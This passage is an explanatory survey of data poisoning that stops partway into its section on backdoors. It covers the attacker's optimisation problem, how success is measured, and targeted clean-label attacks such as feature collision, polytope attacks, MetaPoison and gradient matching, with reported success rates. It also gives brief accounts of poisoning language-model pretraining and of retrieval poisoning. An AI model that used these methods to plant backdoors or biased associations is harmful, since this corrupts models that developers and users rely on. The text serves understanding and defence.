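# Data poisoning attacks that implant targeted misassociations or biased patterns in trained models

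## What data poisoning is and how its success is measured

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, only a way to get something into its training data, such as a web page, an email or an answer in a paid labelling job. Some attackers only want the model to work badly. Others want to plant a specific wrong prediction, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, a false belief, or a bias for or against somebody, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. These specific changes are harder to notice because the model still passes the usual quality tests.

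### How examples shape a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training example pairs an input x with a label y, the output the model should give. For an image classifier, the input is a photograph and the label is the name of the object in it. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the label. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly taking a small batch of examples and moving each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − αg, where α is the step size and g is the average of the loss gradients for the examples in the batch.

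Because g is an average, someone who wrote one of the hundred examples in a batch contributes a hundredth of that step. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, since the other ninety-nine examples outweigh it. But when an input, or a feature of inputs, occurs almost only in the attacker's examples, little in the clean data counteracts their small effects, which add up. Large neural networks also have enough spare capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse on benign ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

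### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers often write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem wrapped around another:

Choose P, with |P| ≤ n, to minimise A(θ\*),

where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

D is the clean training data. P is the set of poisoned examples, |P| is their number, and n is the largest number the attacker can get in. D ∪ P is the two sets together, on which the developer unknowingly trains. L is the training loss, the sum of ℓ over all those examples, and θ\* stands for the parameters that training arrives at. A is the attacker's loss, a number that is small when the model does what the attacker wants. So the second line describes a developer training as usual, and the first an attacker who anticipates the result. (An attacker who alters existing examples moves them from D to P.)

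Attacks differ in A and in the restrictions on P. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives three versions of A. For general damage, the attacker maximises the model's loss on clean examples, so A is that loss with a minus sign. For one wrong prediction, A has two parts, the ordinary loss on clean examples, which keeps the model working, and the loss on the chosen input with the label the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the second part covers inputs that contain the trigger. A clean-label attack further restricts P to examples whose labels a human would call correct, so the attacker can make only small changes to their content.

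The two-level problem is hard to solve because the attacker has to know how each candidate change to a poisoned example would alter the retrained model, and retraining for every candidate takes far too much computation. Simple models allow a shortcut. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) calculates how the trained classifier shifts when a training example changes, which is possible because the optimum of a support vector machine is well enough behaved. For deep networks the same calculation takes too much computation, so later attacks approximate it or drop it. Many backdoor attacks involve no optimisation. The attacker chooses a trigger and adds it to some examples along with the desired label, and the model learns the association during training. The two-level problem therefore defines the attack better than it describes how attackers work. It is also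 an idealisation, because training a large network rarely reaches an exact minimum, and two runs on the same data end with different parameters.

### What attackers want

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by what the attacker violates: the availability of the system, its integrity (whether its outputs serve its intended purpose), or the privacy of its data. For generative models it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the system. Poisoning can serve all four goals. Privacy was the last to draw attention. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy in 2022, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which poisoning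 makes membership inference easier.

An availability attack aims to cause general damage. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. The poison rotates the boundary between the two classes, and the model misclassifies many signs. There is a theoretical limit to how much poisoning any learner can withstand. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on only one input, which makes up a share ε of the clean data. An attacker who controls a share η of the training set fills that share with copies of this input, all with the wrong label. Clean copies of the input then make up (1 − η)ε of the training set. When η = (1 − η)ε, or equivalently η = ε/(1 + ε), both labels occur equally often and no amount of data reveals which rule is true. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* gives it as a well-known result that no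 learner can guarantee an error rate of ε beyond this threshold. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is about 4.8% of the data.

Real learners can be much more fragile than that. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Still, a developer who watches standard accuracy measures will usually catch general damage. The formula also suggests why narrower goals can require less poison. If an input makes up a millionth of the clean data, an attacker needs only about a millionth of the training set to put it in dispute. If a trigger never occurs in clean data, the attacker has no clean examples to outweigh. This is a worst-case argument about idealised learners, and it does not predict how much poison an attack on a neural network needs.

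The other goals violate integrity. In a targeted attack, the model gets one or a few chosen inputs wrong, though nobody modifies them at test time. In the street-sign example, the boundary changes only around a single stop sign. In a backdoor attack, the model classifies any stop sign that bears the trigger as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

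That last point fits image classifiers better than language models. A planted bias may affect every text about a politician, a product or a political issue, and ordinary users bring these up without any help from the attacker. NIST has no separate class for biased associations. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 papers, covers them with two additions to the older vocabulary. The attacker may select the affected inputs by subject, without changing them, and may define success by a property of the output, such as its sentiment or the presence of an insult.

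Sources use the term "targeted poisoning" differently. The NIST taxonomy's section on generative AI gives the example of a model that wrongly summarizes texts containing a trigger phrase, which most researchers would call a backdoor.

### What attackers know and control

Control over labels matters most, because an attacker who has it can easily carry out a targeted attack by inserting several copies of the target with the wrong label. Research on targeted attacks has therefore concentrated on the clean-label case, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. This case is realistic for malware detectors, because anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database, but antivirus software assigns the label. The distinction nearly disappears in language-model pretraining, because the author of a web page writes both the context, which is the input, and the words that follow it, which are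 the label.

Attackers also differ in the stage of training they can reach. Some poison the data used to train a model from scratch, while others poison the smaller dataset used to fine-tune an existing model. Zhao and colleagues list pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment (training on judgements of which answer is better) as separate stages at which a language model can be poisoned. The later stages use far less data, but outsiders may find that data harder to reach.

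A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Attackers without access to the real model can train a substitute on similar data, craft poisoned examples against it, and hope that they also work on the real one. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's training data, which they called generally unrealistic but defended as a worst-case analysis. Milder forms of this assumption remain common. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Some attacks also require knowing in advance the exact input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A high success rate under such assumptions is weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

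### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Several other attacks produce similar symptoms without changing the training data. In an adversarial input attack, also called an evasion attack, an attacker slightly alters a test input to fool an unpoisoned model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this attacker needs no access to training data. An input containing a backdoor trigger can look much the same, but the trigger works only because of earlier poisoning.

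Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads while it works. It succeeds because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A related attack poisons retrieval sources. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can plant a false or manipulative document where the system will find it. Researchers call this knowledge-base poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues class it with prompt injection. That classification makes sense because the model's parameters don't change and the effect ends once the operator deletes the document. After data poisoning, deleting the source does not fix models that have already trained on it. The same web page can mislead a current chatbot that finds it through search and a later one that trains on it.

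In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters or the training code directly, for instance by publishing a tampered model for others to download. Papers often call this "poisoning" too, but its difference from data poisoning matters when comparing results. An attacker who runs the training can do things that the author of a web page can't, such as rewrite the loss function.

### Measuring success

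The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test cases in which the target behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs that the attack does not target. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a pattern similar but not identical to the trigger that do not activate the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check how precise a backdoor is. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data.

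A hypothetical classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker has poisoned 100 of its 100,000 training reviews so that the classifier labels negative reviews as positive when they contain a trigger. The poison count is 100 and the poison rate is 0.1%. The developer becomes suspicious, trains a second model without the poisoned reviews, and compares the two.

| Measure | Test cases | Model without poison | Poisoned model |
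|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1,000 ordinary reviews | 940 correct (94.0%) | 937 correct (93.7%) |
| ASR | 500 negative reviews with the trigger | 30 rated positive (6%) | 460 rated positive (92%) |
| Near-trigger accuracy | 500 negative reviews with a similar phrase | 470 rated negative (94%) | 455 rated negative (91%) |

The attack worked, but clean accuracy does not reveal it. The unpoisoned model's ordinary mistakes already produce an ASR of 6%, so the poison accounts for 86 of the 92 percentage points. The test also has to exclude reviews that were already positive. If they made up half of the triggered cases, even an unpoisoned model would have an ASR of about 50%. The small drop in near-trigger accuracy could mean that the backdoor sometimes responds to the wrong phrase, or it could be chance.

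These measures need adapting to other attacks. A targeted attack on one input either succeeds or fails in a given model, so calculating an ASR requires many targets or many training runs. For a biased association, Fendley and colleagues allow each output to be scored between 0 and 1, for example by how insulting it is, and average the scores. Definitions also vary between papers. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. A model could score 100% on this measure even if the poisoning had made it worse at other tasks.

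Measuring poison by count or by rate can also lead to very different judgements of the same attack. A larger training set protects a model only if success depends on the rate, because the attacker must then write more poison to reach the same rate. However, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of very different sizes. The rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens, since a long poisoned document makes up a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

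### From malicious noise to web-trained models

Research on data poisoning began as theory in the late 1980s, when Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked what a learner can still achieve if an adversary with unlimited computing power writes some of its examples. Theorists still work on variants of this question. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who picks the subset. Spam filters made the problem practical. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Its precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Vassilev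 and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that derives signatures for computer worms, though the spam experiments look like an earlier case. The two-level formulation followed in 2012. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after Twitter users had taught it offensive statements, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Targeted attacks and backdoors, including BadNets, entered the research literature in 2017, mostly for images. Attention then moved to language models, whose developers gather text from a web that anyone can write to. By 2025 Souly and colleagues were poisoning the pretraining of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

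## Poisoning that changes one chosen prediction

To make a model misclassify one particular input, an attacker has to move the boundary between two classes past that input without moving it much elsewhere. The most direct way to do this is to mislabel training examples, but clean-label attacks have to do it with correct labels.

### Mislabelled points

A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training points of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average, or centroid, is closer. Suppose that each input is a single number, that 100 points of class A average 0, and that 100 points of class B average 10. The boundary is halfway between the centroids, at 5. The target input is 5.5, so the model correctly assigns it to class B, but the attacker wants it assigned to class A.

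The attacker adds k points at 12 and labels them A. Class A now has 100 + k points that add up to 12k, so its centroid moves from 0 to 12k/(100 + k), and the boundary moves to

(10 + 12k/(100 + k)) / 2.

Ten poisoned points move the centroid to about 1.09 and the boundary to about 5.55, just beyond the target, so the model now assigns the target to class A. Nine aren't enough, because they move the boundary only to about 5.495. The poison rate is 10 out of 210, or 4.8%.

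Every other input between 5 and 5.55 changes class along with the target. How much this shows depends on how many inputs fall there. If both classes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the strip would contain about 0.7% of class B, which the model would now get wrong, and about 0.3% of class A, which it would now get right. Clean accuracy would fall from 99.4% to 99.2%. (The model doesn't even fit the poison. It still puts inputs at 12 in class B, because 12 is much closer to 10 than to 1.09.)

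The position of the poisoned points matters as much as their number. The attacker would need 23 points if they were exact copies of the target labelled A, since each copy shifts the centroid less. A single point at 102 would be enough, but anyone who plotted the data would notice it. The number of poisoned points therefore means little without a limit on how unusual they may look. Copies of the target work better against a deep network, which can change its output near one example without moving the whole boundary.

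An attacker who can edit existing data may also flip labels without changing the examples themselves. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in training sets of 8,000 small images. On handwritten digits, the 20% rate lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Random flips push a model in many directions at once, whereas the ten points at 12 all shift the centroid the same way. A model's resistance to random label errors is therefore poor evidence that it would resist a few errors chosen with a target in mind.

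### Predicting the effect of one training example

To choose poison well, the attacker has to predict how each candidate would change the model's output on the target. Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s and 1980s to make this kind of prediction for models with many parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

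Suppose that training arrives at parameters θ\* that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight w, so that training minimises R(θ) + wℓ(z, θ) and arrives at slightly different parameters θ′. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ′) + w∇ℓ(z, θ′) = 0.

If w is small, θ′ is close to θ\*, and ∇R(θ′) is approximately ∇R(θ\*) + H(θ′ − θ\*). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Since θ\* was a minimum, ∇R(θ\*) is zero. To the same accuracy, the gradient at z can stay at its old value, which leaves

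θ′ − θ\* ≈ −w H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*).

Multiplying this shift by the gradient at the target t gives the change in the target's loss:

ℓ(t, θ′) − ℓ(t, θ\*) ≈ −w ∇ℓ(t, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*).

The rightmost term, the gradient at the training example, gives the direction in which that example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian enlarges the pull in directions where the rest of the data barely constrains the parameters, and shrinks it where a change would raise the loss on many other examples. The gradient at the target converts the resulting shift into an increase or decrease in the target's loss. Setting w to 1/n approximates the effect of adding another copy of z, and setting it to −1/n approximates the effect of removing z.

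In the centroid example, this formula works well for one poisoned point but overestimates the effect of nine. The centroid of class A minimises the average of half the squared distances to its points, so the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that one poisoned point at 12 moves the centroid by 12/100 = 0.12, and the true figure is 12/101, or about 0.119. For nine points it predicts 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, which would put the boundary at 5.54 and flip the target. The centroid only reaches 0.99, and the target stays in class B, because the formula treats every poisoned point as if it were the first. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note more generally that a group of examples can change the parameters so much that the approximation becomes inaccurate. They add second-order terms, which improve the estimates for linear models.

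A clean-label attacker needs to know what happens when the content of an example changes. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the pixels of a training image, the gradient at that image changes by about Mδ, where M holds the derivatives of the gradient with respect to each pixel. The target's loss then changes by about

−(1/n) ∇ℓ(t, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ M δ.

The attacker uses this expression to decide whether to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker. Koh and Liang changed the pixels a little, retrained the model, and recalculated the expression, repeating these steps 100 times for each target.

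Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They froze every layer but the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. The unpoisoned model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they tried to cause a misclassification by altering training images specifically for that target. Altering one training image worked for 335 of them (57%), altering two worked for 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one. The changes were too small to see. Ambiguous photographs, such as one showing both a dog and a fish, worked best as poison because the model classified them with low confidence and they already had a large influence on it.

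Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack on support vector machines used mathematics equivalent to Koh and Liang's. Koh and Liang point out that the earlier attack had to alter the images of digits so much that anyone could see the difference. Biggio and colleagues also aimed to raise the overall error rate, while Koh and Liang changed one prediction at a time.

Koh and Liang's setting suited the method, however. They trained only the last layer and froze the rest, which reduces training to logistic regression, for which the derivation holds. Their training set was also small, and they expected larger ones to make the attack harder.

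The assumptions fail in a deep network whose layers are all trained. Training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so ∇R(θ\*) isn't zero. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer describes a return to a minimum. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang compute only its products with vectors instead of writing it out, and they add a damping term that makes the loss curve upwards everywhere. In a test on a small network with 2,616 parameters, their predictions still correlated well (0.86) with the real effects of removing examples. But they measured those effects by continuing to train the same network. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters that the attacker doesn't know and may end up far from θ\*, so the attacker has to design poison for a network that hasn't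 been trained yet.

### Feature collision

Koh and Liang noticed that their changes to the images were tiny in pixels but large in the network's internal representation. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) built an attack on this difference in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. In an image classifier, the layers before the last one, called the feature extractor, turn each image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features. The last layer then separates the classes by drawing linear boundaries between their features. Many developers download a ready-made extractor, freeze it and train only a new last layer for their own task, a practice called transfer learning.

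The attacker chooses a target t, for example a photograph of a fish, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly assign to it, for example a dog. The poisoned image p is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The feature distance ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the network represents the poisoned image almost as it represents the fish. The pixel distance ‖x − b‖² is small when the poisoned image still looks like the original dog image, and β sets the balance between the two. The algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the feature distance and a step back towards the original dog image. A human labeller then correctly labels the result "dog". When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary has to shift to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and the fish next to it in feature space ends up on that side too.

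Shafahi and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish experiment with one poisoned image added to 1,800 clean ones. All 1,099 attempts succeeded, each with a different target, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. The attack required the exact feature extractor but no knowledge of the victim's training data. The last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 examples, so it could fit any set of labels, including the one on the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

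The attack became much weaker when every layer could change during training. The test used a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. The network started from parameters trained on clean data, then trained further with the poison included. A single poisoned image failed to change the target's prediction. Training adjusted the early layers and corrected the flaw in the features that the attack relied on, so the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again. The target aeroplane remained among the aeroplanes, and the final decision boundary hardly moved.

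To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisoned images from different bases and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. This made the target harder to separate from all of the poisoned images, and its features moved into the wrong class. The attack made the network classify birds as dogs about 60% of the time. With aeroplanes and frogs, it succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen targets and for 70% of the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence. The attacked networks started from trained parameters, so the attack had not yet been shown to work on networks trained from scratch.

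### Surrounding the target

Two networks rarely give the same image the same features, so a poisoned image that closely matches the target's features in the attacker's network may differ greatly from them in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that the poisoned images can instead surround the target in feature space, which is easier to achieve than matching it.

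Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of k poisoned images:

f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + cₖf(pₖ), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

Let s be the last layer's score for the attacker's class minus its score for some other class. Because s is linear and the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned images' features, the target's s is the same weighted average of theirs. If the model classifies all the poisoned images as labelled, s is positive for each of them, and so also for the target. If the target instead lies outside the region that the poisoned images enclose, some linear boundary separates it from all of them. That region is a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name.

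The attacker doesn't have the victim's network, so Zhu and colleagues trained m substitutes with feature extractors f₁ to fₘ. They looked for poisoned images that minimise

the sum over i of ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²,

while no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the brightness range. The weights cᵢⱼ may differ between substitutes, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each one. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖² stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. Feature collision with several images is the special case in which the attacker tries to bring every corner of the polytope to the same point.

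Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, retraining only the last layer on 500 other images. Five of the 500 were poisoned images of ships, and the targets were 50 images of frogs, attacked one at a time. With 18 substitute networks, the success rate was close to or above 50% against most of the eight victim architectures, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. When the researchers retrained all the victims' layers, success fell almost to zero. Applying the polytope condition at several depths of the network raised it above 60% for architectures that were among the substitutes, but the attack still worked poorly on GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar to theirs.

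A later version, bullseye polytope, puts the target near the centre of the group of poisoned images, so moderate differences between networks are less likely to leave the target outside the group. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as one of its three main attacks without a trigger.

### Victims that train from scratch

All these methods depend on a feature extractor that stays roughly the same after the attacker has made the poison. A network that trains from scratch has no such extractor at the start. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, therefore returned to the two-level problem and approximated the training process itself. For a given set of poisoned images P, they simulate two training steps:

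θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀; D ∪ P)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁; D ∪ P)

The parameters θ₂ depend on the pixels in P through both steps, so the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would alter A(θ₂), the attacker's loss after those steps, and adjust the pixels to lower that loss. Researchers call this unrolling the training.

Two steps are a tiny part of a real training run. Unrolling the whole run would take too much computation, and Huang and colleagues argue that it would also tailor the poison to one run. They instead average the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. After each adjustment of the poison, the networks train a little further on clean data. Once a network reaches the last stage, it starts again from new random parameters. The poison thus has to work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

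On a pretrained network, about 25 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 100%. For training from scratch, Huang and colleagues poisoned 500 images, or 1%, and the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Each rate is based on 60 trained victim networks, six for each of ten targets. Feature collision never succeeded in their from-scratch tests. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model design and training settings were hidden. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

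The method can also serve other goals, because it can minimise any loss the attacker chooses. In one experiment, the poisoned images came from the target's own class and caused the model to assign the target to a different class, much as someone might submit altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid being identified later. With 10% of the training set poisoned, this worked for all target birds and 95% of target aeroplanes.

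MetaPoison needs a lot of computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would occupy a graphics processor for more than 500 days. Their own method, gradient matching, takes less than four hours. It starts from what an attacker who controlled the labels would do, which is to insert the target with the wrong label. Call the gradient of that example's loss gₜ. A clean-label attacker can't insert it, but can make correctly labelled images whose gradients point in the same direction. The attacker takes some images from the desired class and changes their pixels to minimise

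B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖),

where gₚ is the sum of the poisoned images' gradients. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between gₜ and gₚ. B is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of gradients varies enormously during training, so an exact match throughout isn't feasible.

The mechanism follows from the training step. When the victim moves from θ to θ − αg, the attacker's loss changes from A(θ) to approximately

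A(θ) − α gₜ · g.

The attacker's loss, whose gradient is gₜ, falls whenever gₜ · g is positive, meaning that the gradient g of the whole batch points at least partly in the direction of gₜ. The victim then teaches the network the wrong label for the target without training on the target. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned, the attacker's loss falls at every step and training approaches a point where this loss is stationary. Continued alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker matches the gradients in only one trained network, while the victim's parameters take many other values during training. The evidence for it is experimental. On CIFAR-10, the alignment stayed positive throughout training with the poison but became negative after the early phase without it.

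Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. No pixel changed by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison, about 4% for the bullseye objective and about 1% for feature collision. Each figure comes from only ten targets, with eight victim models for each. Huang and colleagues had reported 72% for MetaPoison on a related network trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and mirroring images during training.

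Data augmentation can weaken the attack because it changes the pixels the attacker chose. In one series of tests, gradient matching succeeded every time when the victim trained without augmentation. The success rate fell to 32.5% when the victim used augmentation and the attacker had not prepared for it. It rose to about 91% when the attacker applied the same kinds of random shifts while making the poison.

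On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images (more than 500), with pixel changes of at most 8 levels, succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The attacker could use a publicly available ImageNet model instead of training one. The attack was weaker against Google's AutoML service, even with changes of up to 32 levels. The wrong label the attacker wanted was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but came first in only one.

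### Results under common conditions

The success rates above are not directly comparable because each group chose its own networks, targets and training settings. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced the older attacks under conditions close to the originals, with 100 trials each. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

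The original experiments trained the victim models with the Adam optimiser and without augmentation. Image networks were more often trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With this optimiser and augmentation, the attacks' success rates fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope. Both rates were below 20% when the victim's architecture differed from the one used to make the poison. The convex polytope experiments had also used only ships and frogs, and random pairs of classes gave very different results.

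Some of the supposedly clean images also looked wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an unrecognisable poisoned cat and an aeroplane covered in noise. All the attacks became weaker when the researchers limited changes to 8 brightness levels. Human inspection may still miss a careful attack. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images with altered content but correct labels.

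Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the 8-level limit and randomly chosen targets. In its transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10, the victim trains a last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned, on top of a frozen feature extractor trained on a different dataset. In the from-scratch tests, the attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 250 of the 100,000 images in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

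| Attack | CIFAR-10, extractor known | CIFAR-10, extractor unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | 32% |

Bullseye polytope succeeds 85% of the time when the attacker knows the victim's extractor, but much less often when the attacker has to guess it, as the next column shows. The two from-scratch columns also differ in how much the attacker knows. The CIFAR-10 figures average over three victim architectures, only one of which the attacker had, while the Tiny ImageNet victims all shared the attacker's architecture. The Tiny ImageNet test also had only 25 trials, too few to conclude that bullseye polytope does better there than gradient matching.

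Geiping and colleagues made poison with several network architectures at once, for cases where the attacker does not know which one the victim uses. In their own run of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, poison made with one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of cases against other ResNet-18 networks, 36% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. When they used six networks, two of each type, success against VGG11 rose to 35%, and the average over the three types rose from about 30% to 41%. An attacker can therefore make up for not knowing the victim's architecture by covering the likely candidates, but this takes more computation.

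The same methods still work in recent tests that favour the attacker. In 2026 Han and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and limits of 8, 16 and 22 brightness levels. Before any defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials and bullseye polytope in 95% to 100%, both against an extractor that the attacker knew. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, where the attacker knew the architecture and the training procedure. Each setting had only 20 trials, so a result of 75% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 53% to 89%. On Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope reached 30%. These are still small image classifiers like those attacked in 2020, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on much larger models.

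Each of these attacks is also designed for one exact image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target from left to right, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a camera system to miss a particular car can't know the angle, light and background of the photograph in advance. One solution is to target many pictures of the same thing. Koh and Liang used 30 photographs of one dog in different poses and places. They altered a single training image to raise the average loss on all 30, which changed the model's prediction for 16. Zhao and colleagues describe a broader version, the subpopulation attack, which makes a model fail on a group of similar inputs while its accuracy on the rest stays the same.

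## Backdoors that tie a trigger to a chosen behaviour

An attacker using a backdoor does not need to know the exact input in advance, because the trigger works on almost any input, including photographs taken long after training. However, someone has to add the trigger to the input.

### A patch and a false label

To plant the simplest image backdoor, the attacker chooses a small patch and a target label, pastes the patch onto some training images from other classes, and changes their labels to the target label. The developer then trains the model as usual. A tester checks whether the attack worked by running the same test images through the model with and without the patch.

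The developer's training loss now has two parts:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), t).

The first sum covers the clean examples, and the second covers the poisoned ones. Here f is the model with parameters θ, T(x) is image x with the patch, and t is the target label. Because the clean images don't contain the patch, the two sums don't require different outputs for the same input.

A simplified model with two classes, t and not-t, shows how training links the patch to t. The model's score in favour of t is s(x) + wτ(x), where s(x) depends on the image's ordinary content and τ(x) is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if not. The probability p that the model gives to t is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − 1)τ(x) for an example labelled t and pτ(x) for an example labelled not-t. Both are zero on every clean image, so the clean data do not change w. A poisoned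 image has the patch and the label t, so its gradient is p − 1, which is negative, and each training step on it raises w.

Suppose a stop sign has a score of s = −6 in favour of "speed limit", which corresponds to a probability of 0.25%. Once w has grown to 9, adding the patch to the same sign raises the score to 3 and the probability to 95%. Without the patch the sign still scores −6, so clean accuracy is the same as it would have been without the poisoning.

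A real network has to learn to detect the patch with parameters that it also uses for other things, which can slightly disturb its ordinary predictions. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined two networks side by side, one for the normal task and one for detecting the trigger, with a final layer that merges their outputs. They asked whether a single network of the usual design could learn to do both.

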